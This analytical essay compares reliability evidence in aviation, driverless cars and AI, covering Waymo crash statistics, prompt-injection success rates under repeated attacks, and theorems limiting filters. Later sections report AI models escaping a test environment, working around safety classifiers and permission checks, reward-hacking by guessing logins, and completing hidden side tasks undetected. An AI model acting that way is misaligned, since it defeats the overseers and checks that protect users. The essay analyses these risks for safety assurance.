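Butler and Finelli, of NASA, started from a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets it runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails. That would take about 1.1 million years of testing with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. They thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten units.

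Cheap computing now lets a developer run a million simulated copies and collect 3 billion hours in about four months. But the bound then applies to the simulator, and someone has to show that the simulated inputs occur as often as they do in flight, including the rare ones that cause accidents.

Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from how quickly past repairs reduced it. They used data from an experiment with six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after one repair and 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would reach the target, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other programs, the last bug needed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Each repair leaves rarer bugs behind, so a developer who repairs only bugs that have caused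 observed failures has to wait longer for each one.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what people believed beforehand. In a simple version of their model, a tester starts with no information and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight without failure, but only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. Prior belief in the system's reliability can raise these odds, but a tester who wants a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must have believed, before the test, in a 50% chance of 999,000. Almost all of the confidence therefore comes from the prior belief rather than the test. In *The Problems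 of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the reliability levels people can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

Redundancy works for pumps, but it is hard to show that it works well enough for software. Several teams could write the same program separately, and the aircraft could follow the majority. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two given versions fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. If just 1% of one version's failures also affect the other, they fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can show that the overlap is small enough. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their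 failures were independent.

### What standards bodies ask of machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked on an equivalent of DO-178C for trained networks, which it calls learning assurance. Its 2024 guidance covers systems that assist a human or work alongside one. Developers have to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that their data is complete and representative of those conditions, and quantify how well the network generalises. They then test the trained network, first on its own and again on the aircraft's hardware. EASA also commissioned a two-year research project, run by Airbus Protect and two partners, to find concrete ways to meet these requirements. It opened a consultation on proposed rules in November 2025.

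The industry's own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation, has worked on the subject since 2019. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In early December 2026 the standard was still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives the end of the month as the new target. Supporting reports, including one on the gaps that reinforcement learning would leave, should follow in June 2027. A US government report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

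Carmakers already have several published standards, each for a different source of danger.

| Standard | Source of danger | What developers have to show |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software, such as a broken sensor or a coding error | A development process as strict as the danger requires, and low rates of random hardware failure |
| ISO 21448 | Harm without any fault, such as a working camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun | Control of the known dangerous situations, and a search for unknown ones that leaves an acceptable risk |
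| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors in AI components, including those that come from the data | A safety argument that covers data, training and monitoring in use |
| UL 4600 | All hazards of a vehicle that drives itself | A safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence |

ISO 26262, which works much like DO-178C, has a strictest hardware target of fewer than one dangerous random failure in 100 million hours, but it sets no such rate for software. ISO 21448 matters more for networks, since a network that misclassifies a pedestrian usually contains no fault in the ordinary sense. The hardest category in ISO 21448 is dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. UL 4600 lists many questions that a safety case must address but sets no pass mark, so a weak argument can follow the format.

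These standards call for developers to collect evidence about one trained network in a defined setting, and none of them calls for a property that holds regardless of the network's weights.

### Operating domain, data coverage and generalisation

Engineers call this setting the operational design domain. For a robotaxi it might be the surface streets of Phoenix, day or night, in dry weather or rain but not snow. A narrow domain is easier to cover with data, and the vehicle can be designed not to drive outside it. The vehicle also has to detect when it has left the domain, which is simple when the limit is a city boundary but hard when it is a condition like "light fog".

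Covering the domain is difficult because conditions combine. Ten features with five possible values each, such as weather, lighting and road type, give nearly 10 million combinations. Engineers can settle for covering every pair of values. There are only 1,125 pairs, and one drive covers many of them. But the data may still lack a combination of three conditions that leads to an accident, such as low sun, a wet road and a cyclist in dark clothes.

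A generalisation bound links a network's error rate on data to its true error rate. For one finished network and *n* independent test examples, with 95% confidence,

true error ≤ test error + √(ln 20 / 2n).

With 10,000 examples, the last term is 1.2 percentage points. If the developer uses the training examples themselves, the bound has to allow for training having picked the weights that suit them. One version does so by covering every possible setting of the weights at once. For 13,000 weights of 32 bits each, there are 2^416,000 settings, and the bound becomes

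true error ≤ training error + √((416,000 · ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n).

Reducing the last term to one percentage point takes about 1.4 billion examples. Researchers have found tighter bounds, but one percentage point is 10 million times as large as 10⁻⁹.

Although this bound holds for every setting of the weights, it only limits how often the network errs on inputs drawn in the same way as the examples. The network can still err on any particular input, so the bound is a different kind of guarantee from the one a causal mask provides.

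### Waymo's record

A lower target is much easier to test. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show they match human drivers in the US, whose rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. At that speed, the human rate is one death in about 3.7 million hours, some 270 times the rate that the aviation target allows for a single kind of failure.

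By the end of June 2026, cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven almost that far, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes to police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts every crash that involved contact with a Waymo car that was moving or in traffic, whoever was at fault.

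| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts were calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from applying the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, to Waymo's crashes and treating the human rate as exact. They are narrow enough to rule out chance as an explanation.

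A biased comparison would be a more serious worry. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the result does not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

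The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside group funded by US insurers, also found reductions when it studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers over about 50 million miles. The first figure ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge from each report whether a person would have called the police. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

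Insurance claims avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

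Waymo's safety gains over human drivers vary by type of crash. It was in 15 intersection crashes with an injury, where human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 88 and 169. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for all US driverless operators without using mileage, and its results are consistent with this pattern.

This is the best evidence that exposure can provide assurance for a system that depends heavily on trained networks, but it does not yet extend to deaths. Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or death" category but does not report them separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Waymo has driven nearly as far as Kalra and Paddock's figure, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

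### What the numbers assume

A bound from past driving applies to future driving only if conditions stay similar. Waymo's five areas have almost no snow, but in July 2026 the company was preparing to run without human drivers in Denver, where snow is common. It also plans to operate in London, Munich and Singapore, and is testing its system on a new model of car. Waymo therefore has to show separately that the system is ready for each new city and for the new car. Its record in Phoenix is relevant to Munich, but there is no formula for how much weight to give it.

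The rule of three also assumes that the software doesn't change. Waymo combines crashes from all its software releases because splitting them by release would leave too few for a reliable comparison. Strictly, the bound describes the average of the versions that drove those miles, and a new release has no record of its own. Waymo calls its crash data a check on its process for approving releases. That is reasonable, and similar to the case for DO-178C, where the record of the process is used in place of a measurement of the product. This reasoning works as long as the next release resembles earlier ones in the ways that matter, but retraining can change a network's behaviour in places that nobody checked.

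Developers can expand driving gradually to limit the harm if this assumption fails. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes this as "confidence bootstrapping", in which each stage of driving provides the evidence for a slightly larger one. In Littlewood and Strigini's simple model, a system that has driven a million miles without a failure has a 91% chance of driving another 100,000 without one, but a 50% chance of driving another million. Small steps reduce the risk taken before the next check, though they don't improve the system.

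The calculation is also valid only if inputs arrive by chance. Pedestrians don't study Waymo's software to find movements it misjudges, but people do search for prompts that defeat a language model, so the average failure rate is of little use for predicting how often they will succeed.

### Pilots and drivers have no invariants either

Nobody can prove that a pilot will never crash. Regulators license people after some training and a few hours of examination, and accept that some will make fatal mistakes. It is arguably inconsistent to demand a proof from a network that has already driven more safely than the people it replaces.

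The objection is convincing for a single car on an ordinary day. A passenger in Phoenix choosing between Waymo and an average human driver should choose Waymo, even without an invariant. Waymo also cites a RAND study which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

The comparison is weaker for redundancy, which aviation depends on. Suppose each of two pilots misses a certain warning one time in a thousand. If their lapses are independent, both miss it one time in a million. Two copies of a network that receive the same sensor readings either both notice the warning or both miss it, so the second copy adds nothing. Pilots' errors are not fully independent either, because pilots share training and can mislead each other. But two people still differ, and the backup controllers used in run-time assurance are useful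 because they differ from the network.

Shared failures also mean that the same average can describe very different risks. If 1,000 cars meet an unfamiliar situation at once and each human driver has a 1% chance of crashing, there will be about 10 crashes. If the same network drives all the cars and there is a 1% chance that it can't handle the situation, there will probably be no crashes, but there is a 1% chance of 1,000. The average is 10 crashes in both cases, and the mileage recorded before the situation arises doesn't show which case applies.

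Waymo's cars have failed together on a small scale. In December 2023, two of them hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. Both wrongly predicted how the truck would move because it was being towed at an odd angle. Two years later, during a power cut in San Francisco, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked streets. Neither event caused serious harm. A crash usually hurts only the people nearby, so many cars in a fleet can fail at once without making each other's failures worse. Errors in air traffic control can be more serious because one wrong instruction can endanger several aircraft.

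Cars that share software can also be corrected all at once. After the truck was hit, Waymo corrected the software in every car, while a human driver's lesson helps mostly that driver. But an update can spread a new mistake to the whole fleet, so developers release updates to a few vehicles first.

Littlewood and Strigini's argument about prior belief shows the main difference between licensing a new driver and approving a new release of a network. A short driving test is enough for a new driver because most of the confidence comes from the record of existing drivers. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and a new driver will almost certainly have the same kinds of strengths and weaknesses as the rest. The test only screens out those who clearly can't drive. For a new release of a network, the only such record is that of its predecessors, and developers don't know in advance how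 much of the earlier behaviour the release has kept.

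## Probabilistic safeguards against an attacker who searches

An attacker, unlike the traffic around a Waymo car, searches for inputs that a system misjudges, and can usually try again after a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A filter that stops 99% of attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with a small probability *p*, an attacker reaches even odds of at least one success after about 0.7/*p* attempts, which is 70 for this filter. Halving *p* only doubles that number.

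### Attack rates in system cards

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The figures come from the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which the security firm Gray Swan built from expert testers' attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, which describes the company's tests of the model, gives two sets of ART results, one for instructions hidden in outside data and one that also includes direct attacks on the model. The Decoder doesn't distinguish between the two.

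In July 2026, Anthropic reported much lower rates for Claude Opus 5, 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after fifteen. These come from a different benchmark, Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI), which covers only hidden instructions. Anthropic switched because recent Claude models had nearly perfect scores on ART. The fall from 63% to 2.0% doesn't measure progress, since both the benchmark and the number of attempts changed.

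The last column of the table applies the formula to the rate after one attempt.

| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | Several attempts | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ART | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ART | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | IPI, July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI, July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |
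| Claude Opus 5 | IPI, September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | IPI, September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

The September figures are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. Opus 5 appears to have become worse between July and September, although it is the same model. Between the two tests, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and hundreds of attacks to the benchmark, and Anthropic began testing with filters that hand some requests to an older model. The new attacks are the likelier cause, because the hand-overs made no difference to Fable 5.1's rate on this benchmark.

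Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest model from another developer in September, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Later Claude models seem to have improved further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, although the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a similar gain for the cheaper Haiku 5.5.

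### Why retries help less than the formula predicts

Every reported figure is lower than independent attempts would produce. The formula assumes the same *p* for each attempt, but a benchmark averages over scenarios of different difficulty. Suppose attacks never succeed in half of the scenarios and succeed 10% of the time in the other half. The average rate is 5%, so the formula predicts a breach in 99% of scenarios after 100 attempts. The true figure is 50%, because retrying never succeeds in the safe half.

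Anthropic tested Opus 5 operating a computer through its screen while an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Five of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. Had the attempts been independent and equally likely to succeed, five successes would have been spread over about four scenarios on average.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because attackers can choose their targets. In the one vulnerable scenario, the success rate was 5 in 200, or 2.5%. At that rate, an attacker who kept trying would have a 92% chance of success within 100 attempts. Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. VentureBeat reports that attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, but succeeded in 78.6% of cases after 200 attempts when the model worked through a graphical interface.

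An attacker can also make one attempt on each of many targets. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker would hijack one assistant on average. The chance of hijacking at least one would be 63% if the outcomes were independent, but the assistants share the same weights, so they may fail together.

### When chance does protect

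Cryptography, which people trust to protect their bank accounts, also depends on attackers being unlucky. A 128-bit key is chosen at random from about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Someone who had tried a trillion keys every second since the Big Bang would have about one chance in a billion of having found it. The formula still applies, but *p* is so small that the attacker's chance of success is negligible for any feasible *k*. This protection assumes that nobody knows a quicker method than guessing, which cryptographers generally believe about modern ciphers but have not proved. They have found quicker methods for breaking some older schemes.

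Randomised smoothing uses chance to protect an image classifier. The computer adds random noise to the image thousands of times, classifies each noisy copy, and gives the most common answer. Let σ be the strength of the noise, and let *p* be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. If *p* is above one half, the answer stays the same for every change to the image that is shorter than

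σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is defined so that a normally distributed quantity has probability *p* of falling below its average plus Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations. For example, with σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.89, the distance is 0.5 × 1.23, or about 0.61. The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, so no classifier can treat the two sets of copies very differently.

The bound covers the worst change of that length, though not larger changes, so it holds even if the attacker knows the network and the strength of the noise and searches for as long as they like. The certificate can still be wrong if the noise sample happened to overstate *p*. If 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, then *p* is at least 0.89 with 99.9% confidence. An attacker who can submit a thousand images might find one with a false certificate, so the operator should require higher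 confidence. Reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes about three times as many copies.

Address randomisation is a probabilistic defence against memory bugs. It places a program's code and data at random positions in memory whenever the program starts, so an attacker who takes control of a pointer doesn't know where to aim it. Shared libraries on older 32-bit systems typically had 65,536 possible positions. If the program keeps the same layout after each failed guess, the attacker can eliminate one position at a time and will succeed within 65,536 guesses. If it picks a new layout each time, the same number of guesses has a 63% chance of success. A leaked address can make guessing unnecessary, because large parts of a program move together and one address can reveal the others.

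Memory tagging gives each small block of memory one of 16 tags and stores a matching tag in every pointer to it. The processor stops the program if the tags differ. After a block receives a new random tag, an old pointer to it still matches one time in 16. An attacker with ten tries has a 48% chance of at least one match, but would crash the program more than nine times on average. One attempt on each of a million phones would pass the check about 62,500 times and cause more than 900,000 crashes, which would alert the manufacturer to the bug. Tagging is much better at exposing widespread attacks than at protecting one device that restarts after every crash without reporting it.

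These examples suggest three conditions under which chance protects against a searcher:

- The attacker can't learn the random choice on which the protection depends.
- The bound on success holds for the worst input, not just for typical ones.
- Attempts are few or costly, or are likely to expose the attacker.

A probabilistic safeguard doesn't need to limit the number of attempts if each attempt is unlikely enough to succeed, as with guessing a cryptographic key.

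| Safeguard | Can the attacker learn the random choice? | Does the bound cover the worst input? | What do retries achieve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic key | No, unless the key leaks | Yes, if no shortcut exists | Practically nothing |
| Randomised smoothing | No, the computer draws new noise | Yes, for changes up to a set length | Little, if the confidence is high enough |
| Address randomisation | Yes, through a leak | No, a correct address always works | Success in the end, if crashes go unnoticed |
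| Memory tagging | Yes, through a leak | No, a matching tag always passes | A 1 in 16 chance each time, and usually a crash |
| Learned filter | There is usually none to learn | No | Success in the end, if the attacker can test in private |

### How learned filters compare

A trained filter that catches 99% of attacks usually gives the same result each time it is run on the same text. The 99% is its average over a set of test attacks, not the chance of catching each one. A language model does sample its answers at random, but an attacker can repeat an attempt that sometimes works.

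Anthropic's tests with two automated attackers show that an average is a poor guide to the worst input. Gray Swan trained both attackers on the same 40 coding scenarios, but trained the newer one for longer and on more varied attacks. Each had 200 attempts per scenario, and the table gives the share that succeeded when the models reasoned before answering. The probes in the last column are detectors that check the data for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

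| Model | Older attacker | Newer attacker | Newer attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, and much less robust against the newer one. Anthropic regards the newer attacker as a stress test rather than a forecast, because real attackers can't normally train on the exact tasks they will attack. That is fair, but it means the low rates depend on the attacker's skill and knowledge as well as on the model.

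The results for Fable 5.1 also show that a safeguard against one danger can weaken protection against another. A filter against hacking sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8, an older model, and every successful attack came from those requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach.

Limits on attempts are more promising. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely, and an operator can block an account or sender after a few suspicious messages. This helps only with attempts that the operator sees. Someone who can download the same weights, or use the same product from their own account, can search for an attack in private and send the victim only one that has already worked.

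Developers also combine filters. Anthropic's auto mode uses the probes on incoming data and a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. If each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would get past both. But the same attack may mislead both, just as separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Still, in tests on 129 browser scenarios, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on, while 3.7% of attempts succeeded without it.

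### A limit on fast filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a fast filter cannot always separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, the paper constructs a language model and a second source of prompts that make the model produce harmful outputs. No filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish prompts from the two sources.

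The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but can be opened only by a long calculation whose steps must happen one after another. In a well-known design, the person opening the puzzle squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by N, the product of two primes. Starting from 2 with N = 77, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip the squarings, because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 multiplications, so 2¹⁰²⁴ leaves the same remainder as 2⁴, which is 16. Real puzzles use numbers so large that nobody can find the primes. In the proof, the model has time to open such a puzzle but a much faster filter doesn't, so the filter can't determine what the prompt asks for.

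Ball and colleagues also consider filters that check answers instead of prompts. They show that for every language model there is another, about equally fast, that gives harmful answers by some standard, yet no efficient filter can distinguish its answers from the original's, even if the filter is allowed more time than the model. Neither the model nor the filter can consult this standard of harm directly. The result fits cases such as a long business plan whose effects nobody can work out from the text.

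Both results show that such models exist, but they don't show that any product is one. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may behave in a contrived way, but note that seemingly artificial weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real thefts. The theorem about prompts doesn't apply to a filter that takes as long to run as the model, or one that can inspect the weights. Ball and colleagues reply that if a trusted filter were as powerful as the model, there would be little reason to use the untrusted model. They apply the same argument to Bengio's proposal to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for more capable agents.

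Their conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe is too broad if it includes every outside safeguard, because the theorems only limit safeguards that have to judge content. A reference monitor that refuses all payments to unknown accounts doesn't need to recognise a harmful prompt, and the fence theorem holds whichever texts the model obeys.

### Near a solution, or in need of fixed limits

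Opus 5 had no breaches in 129 scenarios, but The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that this holds only with auto mode on. By the rule of three, the result is compatible with breaches in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, and a new kind of attack might succeed more often. Some people still regard the recent results as close to a solution. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who was more excited by Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection than by its other scores and called the model very hard to attack successfully. The Decoder's article is nearly as optimistic.

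In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) considers prompt injection impossible to prevent in general but sees rapid progress in specific cases. One reader objected that the proof behind the impossibility claim concerns users who write harmful prompts themselves, not instructions hidden in data, and that other architectures might avoid the problem.

Others want limits that don't depend on a model's judgement. Examples are David C's advice to restrict what a model can do after it reads outside text and Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a deterministic defence. Supporters of such limits can also point out that progress isn't steady. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt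 injection than before, and criticised Anthropic for reporting this beneath a reassuring headline.

Much of the disagreement is about stakes. A filter that makes attacks succeed less often is more useful when fixed code also limits what the attacker gains from each success. Suppose a malicious email costs 1p to send and a successful one lets the attacker steal £500. At a success rate of 0.1%, each email earns 50p on average. A filter alone would have to reduce the rate to 1 in 50,000 before the attacker only broke even, and a developer can't easily establish such a low rate against attackers who haven't appeared yet. But if fixed code limits unapproved payments to £10, the attacker only breaks even at 0.1%. A low success rate isn't enough where a single success would be disastrous and nobody can cap the damage.

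### When training or the model does the searching

Reinforcement learning can search for weaknesses without anyone intending it, because it tries many actions and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Suppose a model initially fools its grader once in a million attempts, and training includes ten million attempts. At that rate it would succeed about ten times on average, but each success makes the next more likely, so the formula with a fixed *p* underestimates the problem.

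Anthropic found that some computer-use tasks used to train Fable 5.1 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details. Related ways of cheating then appeared in tasks outside the training set. The company checked all the computer-use tasks in its training mix and removed the faulty ones from future runs.

Developers have an advantage over someone defending a public website, because they can record every attempt that training makes. They can also keep some tests out of training, so that gradient descent doesn't optimise against them directly. But these tests lose value if developers keep retraining until a model passes. Suppose a test misses a deceptive model 5% of the time, and each retraining produces another deceptive model with an independent chance of passing. After 20 models, the chance that at least one has passed is 64%.

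Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a related case, in which an AI system repeatedly proposes changes to its own weights and a classifier decides which to accept. At step *n*, let δₙ be the chance that the classifier accepts an unsafe change, and let Tₙ be the chance that it accepts a safe one. The sum of all the δₙ should stay finite, to limit the total risk, while the sum of all the Tₙ should grow without limit, so that the system can keep improving. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features that the classifier sees, then

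Tₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β,

where β is between 0 and 1 and C depends on how far the two kinds of change differ. Suppose C = 2, β = 3/4 and δₙ = 0.01/n². Then Tₙ is at most 0.063/n^1.5, and these values add up to less than 0.17. Even if every proposal were safe, the classifier would on average accept fewer than one of them, however long the system ran.

The theorem assumes that the allowed risk falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some *p* above 1, and that the distributions of safe and unsafe changes stay the same. For some slower schedules, a classifier can in principle meet both requirements. Scrivens therefore also gives a limit for a finite number of steps, N, and a total risk budget, B. When the classifier's features follow normal distributions whose averages are Δ standard deviations apart, it can accept at most

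N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

safe changes. For a million steps, B = 1 and Δ = 1, that is about 87, whereas Scrivens estimates about 500,000 for a verifier that accepts only changes it can prove safe.

The gap depends heavily on Δ. With Δ = 5, the same formula gives the classifier about 597,000, so a classifier with good enough features could match the verifier over this period. Scrivens measured separations below 0.1 in three systems, which suggests that classifiers there would fall short of the verifier. The verifier needs an exact definition of safety. Scrivens's example uses a Lipschitz bound to accept new weights that lie close enough to weights already known to be safe. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it accepted 35% of safe changes, but the guarantee relied on estimated bounds. The result concerns changes to weights and doesn't limit filters on prompts.

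A model can also search for ways around safeguards while it works. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that this disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Less dramatic cases occur in ordinary use, where Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, apparently to finish the user's task. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, which could still be nearly 100 per million.

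The three conditions also apply when the searcher is a model. A cryptographic key protects a system from a model as well as from a person, provided the key isn't stored where the model can read it. An agent working inside a system is more likely than an outsider to find such secrets. It can also make thousands of attempts with little effort, so the operator has to notice failed attempts and stop the agent.

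### The objection that alignment has no attacker

Someone could accept these points about security and still doubt that they matter for alignment. If a model has no goal of deceiving its users, nobody is searching for cases where its honesty fails, and its failures are accidents. Average failure rates are then as informative as they are for Waymo's cars, and protection against the worst input is the wrong standard.

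The objection is right about many everyday failures. A model that invents a reference when an honest user asks for a reading list isn't an adversary, and halving the rate of such mistakes halves the harm. The figures also suggest that a model trying to finish a task gets around safeguards far less often than a dedicated attacker does. The task doesn't require most of the possible violations, so the model has no reason to look for them.

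But the credential guessing shows that training can find and reinforce a weakness without anyone intending it. More importantly, the objection assumes that the model has no aim that conflicts with its users' interests, which is part of what alignment tests are meant to establish. A model with such an aim could behave well whenever it suspected a test, so its average in testing would not predict its behaviour elsewhere. Mythos 5.1 is among the best of the models Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which the company treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Developers can rely on average rates to the extent that they have other evidence against hidden aims, for example from examining the model's internal workings. For actions that could do irreversible harm, fixed limits are safer because they don't depend on that evidence.
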